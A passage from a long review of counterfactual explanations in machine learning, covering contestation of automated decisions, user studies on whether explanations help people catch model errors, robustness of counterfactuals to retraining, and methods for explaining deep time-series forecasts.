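Counterfactuals are more useful when the complaint is about what a decision depends on. If a rejected job applicant would have been offered an interview had he been white, Huang and Grote think that alone can justify demanding a reversal. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't matter, and a valid counterfactual is direct evidence of the forbidden dependence. Finding such a counterfactual may take many attempts, though. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features.

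The employer has little incentive to check every counterfactual, and could disclose only harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore want people to pose several what-if queries of their own. Someone who suspects that he was rejected because of a personality test could check that directly, instead of being told that a PhD would have helped. The number of queries must be limited, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Since people may not know what to ask, the proposal also includes case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, which makes it much more expensive than sending an automatic explanation.

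### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

The two papers agree on what-if access but differ on how much evidence must prove. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make a decision maker change the decision. Huang and Grote call this an "overturn standard" and adopt a weaker "triggering standard", under which evidence justifies a review if it shows a serious possibility of error.

Aisha's pay slips and loan statements would meet both standards. A 14-to-6 split among models fits the weaker standard better, although it is on Freiesleben and colleagues' list of evidence that can justify a reversal. A counterfactual that glaringly contradicts common sense might also justify a review, as with the applicant who should have asked for a larger loan. But if every nearby counterfactual counted, everyone close to the threshold would be entitled to a review.

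Freiesleben and colleagues assume that lenders and honest applicants both want the correct decision, and leave conflicts of interest to future work. Huang and Grote assume that these interests conflict, which is why they care so much about who chooses the queries.

### Sorting anomalies in taxi data

These arguments concern what an explanation can prove. People may still find errors more often with explanations than without them, and only experiments can show whether they do.

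In *Towards Meaningful Anomaly Detection*, Schemmer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) tested counterfactuals on a task much like the grid engineer's. They trained an autoencoder on hourly records of New York taxi trips and used it to flag unusual periods in 2018. Participants saw eight of these periods and judged whether extreme weather had caused each one. Four were caused by extreme weather, three by public holidays, and one by neither.

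All participants saw charts of six quantities, such as the number of trips and tips as a share of the fare, with the previous three weeks for comparison. Half of them also saw a counterfactual, labeled "expected values", which showed how the data would have had to look for the detector not to flag them. On average, the counterfactual changed 3.2 of the six quantities. A tutorial had taught both groups the typical signs, such as fewer and shorter trips and more generous tips in a storm.

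Participants with counterfactuals classified 70.2% of the periods correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without them (p = 0.021), which is little better than guessing. The participants with counterfactuals weren't significantly faster, and they didn't find the display significantly easier or harder to use.

In their small experiment, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 66 people online and analyzed 43, after removing those who rushed, those who failed comprehension questions, and two outliers, both in the counterfactual group. The participants had to tell one kind of rare event from another, using signs they had just learned. Because all the anomalies were real events, participants never had to decide whether the data or the detector was wrong.

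Other evidence in favor of counterfactuals measures how people respond to them, not whether they expose wrong predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 118 people who weren't medical experts. Counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, satisfaction and trust, although more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

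### Spurious patterns that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with a known fault and tested whether explanations revealed it. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They called a model spurious if adding the same feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

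In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been told about possible spurious signals. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Those who got explanations saw one of three kinds: SmoothGrad, which highlights important pixels; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept; or the most influential training images. The median ratings were as follows.

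| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who hadn't been told what to look for, explanations lowered the rating of the spurious model to the middle of the scale, meaning they doubted the model but did not reject it. The training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much. Only people who had been told what to look for and who used TCAV rejected the spurious model.

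Highlighted pixels could also wrongly suggest that a model relies on a feature. When Adebayo and colleagues put the hospital tag on an X-ray, the attribution methods often highlighted it even for a model that didn't rely on it. They tested only image models and didn't include counterfactuals. Removing the tag and running the model again, as in a what-if query, could settle whether the model relies on it, but someone has to suspect the tag first.

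### Clinicians shown a biased model

Doctors know far more about their task than online participants know about taxis, so one might expect them to notice a bad explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomized 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They saw two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions, three of them from a systematically biased model. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

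| AI input | Change in accuracy from 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat or hurt slightly, but they didn't protect clinicians from most of the loss.

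More recent experiments suggest that a persuasive explanation can make errors harder to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice included a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it included a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't.

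Expertise seems to offer some protection. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, persuasive explanations in plain language made the public more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among physicians.

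An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) examined how people read chest X-rays with the help of an imperfect AI. Explanations helped when they and the AI's advice were both correct or both wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, people were more likely to agree with the advice. This is a particular worry for counterfactuals, because a valid counterfactual is true of the model even when the prediction is wrong.

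At least one result is more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study about radiology reports, some readers who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one after seeing an explanation of the AI's answer, which was also wrong, apparently because the explanation made them think again.

Researchers have also tried other ways to protect people from bad predictions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned that the AI could be wrong later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often it had erred. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) withheld inaccurate predictions from 134 clinicians and showed them to another 125. Withholding them recovered part of the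 accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them, though the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. It also led clinicians to miss more cases that needed treatment.

Direct evidence of an error may not be enough for people to recognize it either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI that labeled fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, although all the patients responded equally well. The physicians treated the patients one by one and saw results that contradicted the labels, but still struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

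## How explanations change with retraining and small shifts in data

A rejected loan applicant may be told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and then need a year to reach it. By then the lender may have retrained its model, and the new model may require a higher income, even though the explanation was correct for the old one.

A counterfactual can be stable in four ways. It is stable under a new random seed if it stays valid when an engineer retrains the network on the same data from different starting weights. It is stable under changes to the training data if it stays valid when the engineer retrains with a little data added or removed. Counterfactuals are stable under input noise if the same model gives similar ones for nearly identical inputs. A counterfactual is stable under imprecise execution if it stays valid for someone who makes almost exactly the suggested change.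 *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on all four.

### How a small shift breaks a counterfactual

The January counterfactual of 35.3 °C gives a forecast right at the 33 GW threshold. Suppose the records contain so few hot days that the squares of the degrees above 22 °C sum to only 500. We then add a new day at 40 °C, with demand 2 GW above what the formula gives. Refitting raises the cooling slope from 0.60 to 0.64 and the forecast at 35.3 °C to 33.6 GW. The alarm stays on, so the counterfactual fails, and the nearest valid one is now 34.4 °C. The forecast at the true temperature of 4.0 °C doesn't change, because the cooling slope has no effect there.

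Noise in the input can change an explanation even more. Suppose D is 44 GW and the search can change only the temperature. The alarm is then off between 12.5 and 23.7 °C, and an engineer asks what temperature would turn it on. If the day's mean is 18.0 °C, the nearest answer is 12.5 °C, but if the mean is 18.2 °C, it is 23.7 °C. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) measures this instability as the expected distance between the counterfactual for an input and the one for a slightly perturbed copy. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) proposes reporting several different counterfactuals, which here would give the engineer both answers on both days.

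People who act on the advice may not hit the target exactly. If the applicant aims for £45,000 but his actual income is normally distributed around that target, with a standard deviation of £1,000, he has a 50% chance of falling short. Aiming for £46,650 would cut the risk to 5%. Because a safer target takes more effort, the survey describes a method that lets people choose their own level of risk.

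### How often deep networks' counterfactuals fail

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues measured how many counterfactuals remain valid after retraining. For each of six tabular datasets, they trained a base network and computed counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks that differed only in the random seed, and another 100 with the same starting weights but one training example left out.

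Retraining with new random seeds invalidated between 30% and 77% of the nearest counterfactuals (by straight-line distance). Leaving out a single training example invalidated between 27% and 64%. The highest failure rate was 94%, on the seizure data, for a search method borrowed from research on adversarial examples.

Moving a counterfactual further from the original input makes it more robust in a linear model, because there is only one boundary and every further step leads away from it. A deep network has many boundaries, so a more distant counterfactual can end up close to another one. The demand formula, for example, has two boundaries when D is 44 GW. Starting from a hot day at 30 °C, a counterfactual of 13 °C is further away than one of 18 °C, but it lies only half a degree from the cold boundary. Black and colleagues prove that the same can happen in a network with one hidden layer.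 In their experiments, distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and about 5% on most datasets.

They argue that a counterfactual is safer where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. Their proof covers only retraining of the last layer, and it limits how much the nearby boundary can change rather than how often counterfactuals fail. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an existing counterfactual and looks within a fixed distance of it for the point x′ that maximizes

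∫₀¹ p(t x′) dt

where p is the predicted probability of the desired class. As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from all zeros to x′, so the integral is the average confidence along that line. The program estimates it from ten points. Penalizing steepness directly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large network. The integral is a rough substitute, because a network can be flat along this line and steep in other directions, but it worked well in the tests with new seeds.

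| Dataset | Nearest counterfactuals that failed | Average distance | Failed after Stable Neighbor Search | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% | 4.49 | 6% | 6.23 |
| Seizures | 77% | 8.23 | 13% | 9.60 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 49% | 0.06 | 0% | 0.21 |
| Warfarin dosing | 30% | 0.54 | 0% | 0.90 |
| Home equity loans | 61% | 0.11 | 0% | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 2.65 | 4% | 4.68 |

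The stable counterfactuals are 17% farther away than the nearest ones on the seizure data, and more than 15 times as far away on the home equity data.

### Preparing for the worst change

ROAR, which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) introduced in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, prepares for a change in the model instead of looking for a calm region. With λ on the output term, as before, it minimizes

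λ × max over δ of loss(f with parameters w + δ, at x′) + d(x, x′)

where w stands for the model's parameters and δ for a change to them of limited size. The program alternates between two steps. It finds the δ that does the most damage to the current counterfactual, then moves the counterfactual slightly to reduce that damage. In the January example, if the cooling slope can change by at most 0.05, the worst case is 0.65. The counterfactual becomes 34.3 °C, and the change grows from 4.7 to 5.7 degrees.

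For a deep network, ROAR uses LIME's linear approximation, so its counterfactuals are designed to withstand changes in that approximation, not in the network itself. It still helped when Upadhyay and colleagues tested it on real shifts in data. For small-business loans in California, 97% of ROAR's counterfactuals remained valid for a network trained on data from a different period, compared with 52% of conventional ones, but the average change they required was 4.9 rather than 3.8. For student records from two Portuguese schools, ROAR raised validity from 48% to 97% but doubled the average change. On German credit data with corrected coding errors, only 72% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid for the new network, and 22% were already invalid for the original one.

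Other methods can guarantee that a counterfactual stays valid when the model's weights change within set limits. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, replace every weight with an interval and compute the lowest score that any weights in those intervals could give. If that score is high enough for the desired class, they certify the counterfactual. In their small example, the score is −x₁ + x₂, and an input needs at least 0 to get the desired class. The input (0.7, 0.5) has the counterfactual (0.7, 0.7), which scores exactly 0. If each weight can change by up to 0.1, its score could fall to −1.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.14. The point (0.7, 0.86) would still score at least 0.004, so the guarantee requires raising x₂ by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

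On home equity data, with networks of at most 20 neurons per layer, 22% of the nearest counterfactuals survived retraining, compared with all of the certified ones. Certification increased the average distance from 0.014 to 0.031 when the intervals allowed each weight to change by 0.02, and to 0.049 when they allowed 0.04. It also made the counterfactuals less plausible, raising their score on a standard outlier measure, where ordinary points score about 1, from 1.4 to 3.0. Using the nearest certified training example instead lowered that score to 1.1 but tripled the distance to 0.150.

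These certificates cover small updates to an existing network. Training from scratch can give completely different weights, even if the predictions hardly change. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore define a natural model change by its effect on predictions, which must stay similar for realistic inputs. They sample points around a counterfactual and average

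p(xᵢ) − |p(x′) − p(xᵢ)|

where xᵢ is a sampled point. This rewards high confidence nearby and penalizes variation. On home equity data, using this measure raised the share of counterfactuals that survived new seeds from 39% to 98%, and the average distance from 0.40 to 1.02. The accompanying theorem is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the retrained model's average output around the counterfactual stays close to the original's, which is much of what an applicant would want to know. Hamman and colleagues also prove that no counterfactual is safe from every similar model, because one can always construct a model that differs only around that point.

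### A guarantee against the wrong change

Until recently, each research group tested its method on model changes of its own choosing. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) ran six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same cases. It then tested the resulting explanations against eight kinds of model change, including new seeds, resampled data, different architectures and small random changes to the weights.

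One certified method, APΔS, kept 94% of its counterfactuals for breast tumors valid under small weight changes, but only 11% when networks were retrained with new random seeds. Its certificate covered only weight changes of less than 0.008, and Kostrzewa and Zięba found differences at least 80 times as large between independently initialized networks. When they gave APΔS that larger limit, it returned no counterfactuals.

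The most reliable method was RobX, which moves a counterfactual toward a training example where the model's output is high and steady. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under every kind of model change, but its stricter version required the largest changes to the input on every dataset. BetaRCE, described in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), lets the user define which model changes to prepare for, including new seeds and new data. More than 91% of its counterfactuals stayed valid throughout, and its changes to the input were smaller on average than those of either RobX version on all four datasets. These results come from small networks with two layers of 32 neurons and only tabular data.

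### Asking for a margin of confidence

Many of these methods raise the model's confidence in the counterfactual as a side effect. Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, let the user choose that confidence. Their method, TRUST, looks for the nearest input with a predicted probability close to a target such as 0.85, instead of barely above 0.5. They use it with a probabilistic Tsetlin machine, a classifier that adds up the votes of logical rules. Each condition in a rule applies only with some probability, so the rules can vary between runs.

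In one example, a 56-year-old had surgery for breast cancer in 1965, with cancer in nine lymph nodes. For a prediction of survival beyond five years, the counterfactual with a target of 0.50 has four affected nodes, and the one with a target of 0.85 has two. An important rule supports survival for patients aged 73 or under with at most four affected nodes. There is about a 22.5% chance that this limit tightens to three, in which case the rule would still support survival for the counterfactual with two nodes but not for the one with four. Patients can't choose to have fewer affected nodes, so the counterfactuals explain the prediction but don't give the patient any advice.

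Abeyrathna and colleagues tested stability only by adding slight noise to the counterfactuals for ten cases in each of four datasets, and didn't retrain the model. On one artificial dataset, raising the target confidence from 0.50 to 0.85 increased the share of noisy copies that kept the desired class from 35% to 100%. It also increased the counterfactuals' distance from the original cases from 0.30 to 0.37. On the surgery data, the search overshot the lower target, with an average confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.50. The counterfactuals for the higher target were closer to the original patients than those for the lower one, so this dataset doesn't show the trade-off in the patient example. Black and colleagues' work suggests that high confidence alone may not keep a counterfactual valid after retraining if the model's output changes steeply nearby.

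### Whether instability refutes an explanation

Refitting the demand formula doesn't change what the old formula gives at 35.3 °C, so the explanation is still correct for an engineer who wants to know why that version raised the alarm. But a correct explanation of last year's model is little help to an applicant who has spent a year following advice based on it.

Instability matters more if the engineer wants to know whether the model has learned a representative pattern. When equally accurate networks trained on the same data put the boundary in different places, the data don't determine where it belongs, and the counterfactual partly reflects the random seed. Hamman and colleagues show this with two crescent-shaped groups of points. Networks with different starting weights had very different boundaries where there were few points, but mostly agreed where there were many. A counterfactual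 that fails under new seeds therefore probably lies where there is little training data. The original input may still be ordinary, since the test concerns the changed input.

An explanation can also fail after new data arrive because the relationship it describes has changed. If households have bought air conditioners, the cooling slope really has risen, and an explanation that stayed the same would be out of date. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) argues that whether explanations should stay constant or reflect such changes depends on the application.

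Part of an explanation can also be stable when the rest changes. The refit moved the counterfactual from 35.3 to 34.4 °C, but in both cases the alarm would have stayed off if the temperature had been several degrees lower. An engineer could retrain a model several times and report only what recurs, but recurrence wouldn't show that the pattern is sound. Networks retrained on the newsgroup messages would probably all learn to use the word "Posting", because it predicts the class throughout the training data.

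### When methods disagree

Explanations can differ even if the model and the input stay the same. For the January forecast, different searches gave 35.3 °C, 36.0 °C with a demand of 29.2 GW, and 13 °C, depending on how a small or acceptable change was defined. Two attribution methods can also credit features differently because they handle missing features differently. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) lists sensitivity to a method's own settings as a separate problem.

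The differences can be large. For the same wines and the same networks, the average change in Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests ranged from 0.24 to 1.30, depending on the method. Someone who saw only the longest change might think the model was very sure of its original answer, while someone who saw only the shortest might think it was a close call. Both counterfactuals would be true, but only the shorter one is much help in judging how close the boundary is. Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that whoever builds a model can also manipulate the explanations people receive.

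### When people follow the advice

Advice can change the data that a later model learns from. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 90 of 100 past borrowers with a bank balance of $30,000 repaid. The lender tells rejected applicants to reach that balance. Another 100 people do so by borrowing from relatives, and only 60 of them repay. A model retrained on all 200 cases would estimate a 75% chance of repayment at that balance and reject everyone who has it, including people who saved the money themselves. If a higher balance had itself made people more likely to repay, the advice could have remained valid.

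Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. If a lender can fund 50 loans and already has 50 qualified applicants, it will have to turn ten people away when ten more reach the threshold. Researchers usually measure the share of counterfactuals that stay valid after retraining, considering each person separately. According to the survey, Fonseca and colleagues (2023) extended this measure to many people acting over several rounds.

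A lender could try to keep its promises by adding the counterfactuals to the training data with the desired label. The survey reports that Ferrario and Loi (2022) found this made counterfactuals more likely to remain valid after later shifts. It also warns that the added cases can unbalance the data, because they don't come from real people. In the lending example, the new model would learn that people with a borrowed $30,000 repay their loans, whether or not they do.

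## Counterfactual explanations of deep time-series forecasts

Most tests of stability have used classifiers, for which a counterfactual is valid once the predicted label changes. A deep forecasting model usually predicts several future values at once, such as electricity demand on each of the next fourteen days, so a request for a different forecast has to describe a whole path. Researchers usually describe it as a band, with a lower and an upper limit for each future step. A counterfactual is fully valid if the resulting forecast stays within the band at every step.

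The input is also harder to change realistically because each value in a time series is related to its neighbors. For example, Tuesday's demand is usually close to Monday's, and Sunday's is lower than both. Changing a single past value can create an unrealistic jump, break a trend, or make a Sunday look like a working day, even if the new value would be ordinary on another date.

### Two changes that reach the same band

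Suppose a simple model forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand as the average demand over the past six days. To forecast the day after tomorrow, it drops the oldest day and includes its own forecast for tomorrow. An engineer asks what past demand would have put both forecasts between 31 and 32 GW.

| History | Past six days (GW) | Forecasts (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29, 31, 30, 30, 31, 29 | 30.0, 30.2 |
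| Smooth change | 30, 32, 31, 31, 32, 30 | 31.0, 31.2 |
| Single spike | 29, 31, 30, 36, 31, 29 | 31.0, 31.3 |

Both changes are valid and add 6 GW in total, so a search that minimizes the sum of absolute changes ranks them equally. The smooth change is smaller in straight-line distance (2.4 against 6), but the spike is sparser, altering one value instead of six. The timing of a spike also matters. On the first day, the same 6 GW would raise the first forecast to 31.0 GW but drop out of the average before the second, which would be only 30.3 GW.

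The smooth change looks like a slightly colder week, and most people would probably find it the more sensible answer. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *GenFacts* for classifiers of radar gestures and handwritten letters. Their method, which aims for realistic series, scored highest for interpretability in a human study, and they conclude that sparsity alone is not enough.

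But the spike would be the better explanation if the original history contained an error. Suppose the meter had logged 36 GW on the fourth day instead of 30, and the engineer asked what would bring both forecasts down to 30.5 GW or less. Lowering that one value to 31.7 GW is enough, and it points to the faulty reading. Lowering all six days by 1 GW also works, but it doesn't show which reading is wrong. A penalty on abrupt changes therefore makes counterfactuals more realistic when the recorded history is correct, but less useful for finding recording errors.

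### The first formulation

Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, introduced the band as a target. Their method, ForecastCF, looks for a history that minimizes

Σ vᵢ [(ŷᵢ − αᵢ)² + (ŷᵢ − βᵢ)²]

where ŷᵢ is the forecast for future step i, and αᵢ and βᵢ are the lower and upper limits. The switch vᵢ is 1 if the forecast is outside the band and 0 if it is inside. The two squares together are smallest halfway between the limits, so the search pulls a stray forecast toward the middle of the band and stops pulling once it is inside.

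The program starts from the original history and runs the model. It computes how the sum would change with each past value, adjusts all the values slightly with Adam, and runs the model again. It then resets the switches, because moving one forecast into the band may have pushed another out. The search ends when every forecast is inside the band or after 100 rounds.

Unlike Wachter and colleagues' objective, this one has no term for distance from the original. The counterfactual stays close only because the search starts from the original and takes small steps. With Wang and colleagues' settings, a past value can move by roughly a tenth of the data's range in 100 rounds. The objective also does not keep neighboring values consistent.

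Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF on four kinds of network. GRU and Seq2seq are recurrent networks, which read a history one step at a time. WaveNet applies filters to widely spaced past values, and N-BEATS uses stacks of fully connected layers. The six datasets included cash withdrawals, tourism, share prices and the blood pressure of hospital patients. They compared ForecastCF with two baselines. One searched the training data for the history whose actual continuation came closest to the middle of the band, and used that history as the counterfactual. The other multiplied the whole history by the desired percentage change.

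In all 24 combinations of network and dataset, ForecastCF placed the largest share of forecast steps inside the band. Its share ranged from 56% to 100%, against 22% to 97% for the baselines. It also left more past values almost unchanged, though rescaling the history sometimes gave a smaller total change. The share of steps inside the band can overstate a method's success, because those steps need not be consecutive. For GRU forecasts of stock prices, 69% of steps were inside the band, but a stricter score that counts only the unbroken run from the first step was 0.34 out of 1.

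Longer forecast horizons generally required larger changes to more of the history. Search times ranged from 54 seconds for 50 bank series with GRU to 987 seconds with WaveNet.

Whether a counterfactual is valid depends on the forecasts of the same network that is being explained, so these scores are no evidence that the network forecasts well. On share prices, WaveNet's average scaled error was 9.4, where anything above 1 is worse than a naive forecast. Yet 93% of the steps in its counterfactual forecasts were inside the band. The search had found price histories that moved a poor model's forecasts into the band Wang and colleagues wanted, but actual share prices might not have moved there after those histories.

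Wang and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as potentially actionable. In their example, a shop wants its sales forecast to rise, and the counterfactual has lower sales in the first week of the past fortnight and higher sales toward the end. They suggest that a price increase followed by a marketing campaign could have produced this pattern. However, the fortnight is over by the time the shop has the forecast. The shop could use the pattern to plan the next fortnight only if the network's response to past sales reflects how prices and campaigns affect sales.

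### Changing outside inputs instead of the history

Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, leaves the past values of the forecast series alone and changes only exogenous variables, such as advertising. The method, CET-X, can handle several of these, but it still forecasts a single series. It minimizes

Σ wₜ (targetₜ − forecastₜ)² + λ × distance(changed inputs, original inputs)

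Here λ multiplies the distance, so a larger λ keeps the inputs closer to their original values. The weights wₜ set how much each time step counts. A shop could weight every month equally or count only the last month. It can also exclude variables it doesn't control, such as the weather. Excluding them makes sense for planning, but an engineer investigating the January forecast would want to include the temperature, since the fault was there.

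CET-X normally calculates what advertising in recent months would have put sales on target. Future months have no recorded inputs from which to measure the distance, so Kinjo suggests measuring it from the latest values, a recent average or a separate forecast of the inputs.

The forecasts are recursive. A change in advertising alters the next month's forecast, which the program then uses as an input for the month after, so small errors in the model can grow. Suppose the real series keeps 0.90 of any change from one step to the next, but the model has learned 0.95. The difference is slight after one step, but after twenty the model keeps 0.36 of the change and the real series only 0.12. A counterfactual based on the model would therefore recommend about a third of the change needed. Kinjo limits the changes to the last few steps partly for this reason, and partly because advice about the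 past three months is easier to understand than advice about the past ten years.

Kinjo also proposes a smoothness measure that adds up how much the slope changes from step to step. For the demand histories above, it is 8 for both the original and the smooth change, and 24 for the spike. CET-X uses this measure to evaluate counterfactuals, not to find them.

To test the search, Kinjo generated a series from a known rule. Each value was 0.6 times the previous one, plus 0.2 times a first outside input and 0.5 times a second, plus a little noise. Because the rule is linear, algebra gives the exact best counterfactual. With equal weights on all the target steps, the search came within about 0.07 of it on average, for inputs with a standard deviation of 1. When only the last step counted, the average error was 0.21. Over the whole series, the counterfactuals changed the second input about 2.4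 times as much as the first, close to the true ratio of 2.5.

In a second synthetic series, the inputs acted mainly through their squares, and the average changes to them were close to zero. Individual changes were large but canceled out, because either raising or lowering an input could increase the output. Someone who looked only at the averages would have missed the inputs' strong influence.

The real example shows how easily people read such results as facts about the world. Kinjo used five years of Google searches in Japanese to predict searches for sake from searches for "washoku" (Japanese cuisine) and "nabe" (hot pot). To raise the forecast, the counterfactuals increased searches for washoku steadily and searches for nabe in the most recent months. Kinjo interprets this to mean that making these foods more available would boost sake sales. But the data don't include sales, and searches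 for sake and hot pot follow similar seasons, so cold weather might drive both. Promoting hot pot in July might therefore do little for sake.

### One rule for every history

ForecastCF and CET-X start a new search for each forecast. In *ConTex*, Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) instead train a second network to generate the changes. After training, this network applies the same rule to each history in a single pass.

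ConTex works as follows:

1. One encoder summarizes what happens around each step of the history, using filters that cover both short and long stretches.
2. A second encoder summarizes the request, including the center, width and slope of the band, along with the current forecast. Its output rescales and shifts the first summary, so the network can change the same history differently for different bands.
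3. One output head gives each past step a number between 0 and 1, called the mask, for whether to change it. The other gives the size and direction of the change.
4. The program multiplies the two outputs, adds the result to the history, and runs the forecaster again.

In the six-day example, a mask of 1 on the fourth day and 0 elsewhere, with a strength of 6 GW, would produce the spike. The forecaster stays fixed during training, while ConTex learns to make small changes, concentrated in a few time steps, that keep the forecast within the band and near its middle. The mask alone can also serve as an explanation, since it marks the past steps that matter for reaching the requested forecast.

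Voets and colleagues criticize ForecastCF's tests because each target band depended on the input's level and spread, which made it easier to reach. They instead used flat and rising bands set at chosen percentiles of the forecaster's outputs, regardless of the input. They compared methods on four datasets and four forecasters, including the transformer PatchTST. The averages over the 16 combinations were as follows:

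| Method | Forecast steps inside the band | Past steps left almost unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ConTex | 91% | 64% |
| Retrieving a real history | 89% | 22% |
| Shifting the whole history | 78% | 3% |
| ForecastCF | 61% | 44% |

ForecastCF did worse on average than shifting the entire history up or down. On the cash withdrawals, it placed more than 99% of steps inside the band in Wang and colleagues' tests, but only 32% to 62% here. The forecasters also differed, but a validity score means little unless one knows how hard the target was to reach.

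ConTex beat ForecastCF on validity in all 16 combinations, though with larger total changes. It beat retrieval in only eight. Retrieval is a strong alternative because it returns histories that really occurred, whereas ConTex has no explicit constraint on plausibility. But ConTex leaves more of the original history intact. M4, the smoothest dataset, doesn't distinguish the methods well because about half of its forecasts already met the easiest flat target before any changes.

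The separate heads for where and how much to change the input improve sparsity but not validity. When Voets and colleagues removed the split in a test on the cash withdrawals with one forecaster, the share of valid steps rose from 97.1% to 99.8%, but the share of past steps left almost unchanged fell from 45% to 34%.

ConTex takes about 0.007 seconds per history, compared with 32 to 108 seconds for ForecastCF, but training it takes up to 70 minutes per setting. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly fast method for classifiers, which takes milliseconds per series once trained. The method rewards a network whenever its proposed change produces the desired label, and the network learns to make the change in an autoencoder's compressed space. On average, about 95% of its counterfactuals were valid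 across 13 datasets. Its changes were larger in total than those of most other methods, but they avoided extreme jumps. On small datasets, training took more time than the method saved.

Speed makes it practical to explain every forecast a system issues, but a shared rule has a drawback for spotting anomalies. The network that proposes the changes was trained on ordinary histories, so a corrupted history may be as unlike its training data as it is unlike the forecaster's. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026) prioritizes plausibility instead. It estimates a range of possible future trajectories with quantile regression and searches for counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates.

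### A causal model inside the predictor

Some counterfactuals are unhelpful because they require changing something that nobody can change, such as age. Yan and Wang (2023), in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a network that infers sleep stages from the breathing of a 60-year-old. Because age affects both breathing and sleep, a search for breathing that the network would label "deep sleep" may return the breathing of a 50-year-old.

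Yan and Wang's model, CounTS, includes a causal graph in which background variables, such as age or the recording device, influence both the network's summary of the signal and the label. They call these variables exogenous, but CounTS has to infer them, whereas the exogenous inputs to a forecast are supplied. Following Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals, CounTS estimates the background variables from the signal and the original prediction, holds them fixed while replacing the signal, and recomputes the label. A gradient search then adjusts the new signal until it gives the desired label.

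Yan and Wang prove that CounTS can use ordinary data to calculate the effect of changing the signal if the distribution of the background variables is known. The proof assumes that the graph is right. CounTS has to make the predictions itself, so it can't explain a forecaster already in use. Yan and Wang tested it on labeling recorded signals, not on forecasting later values.

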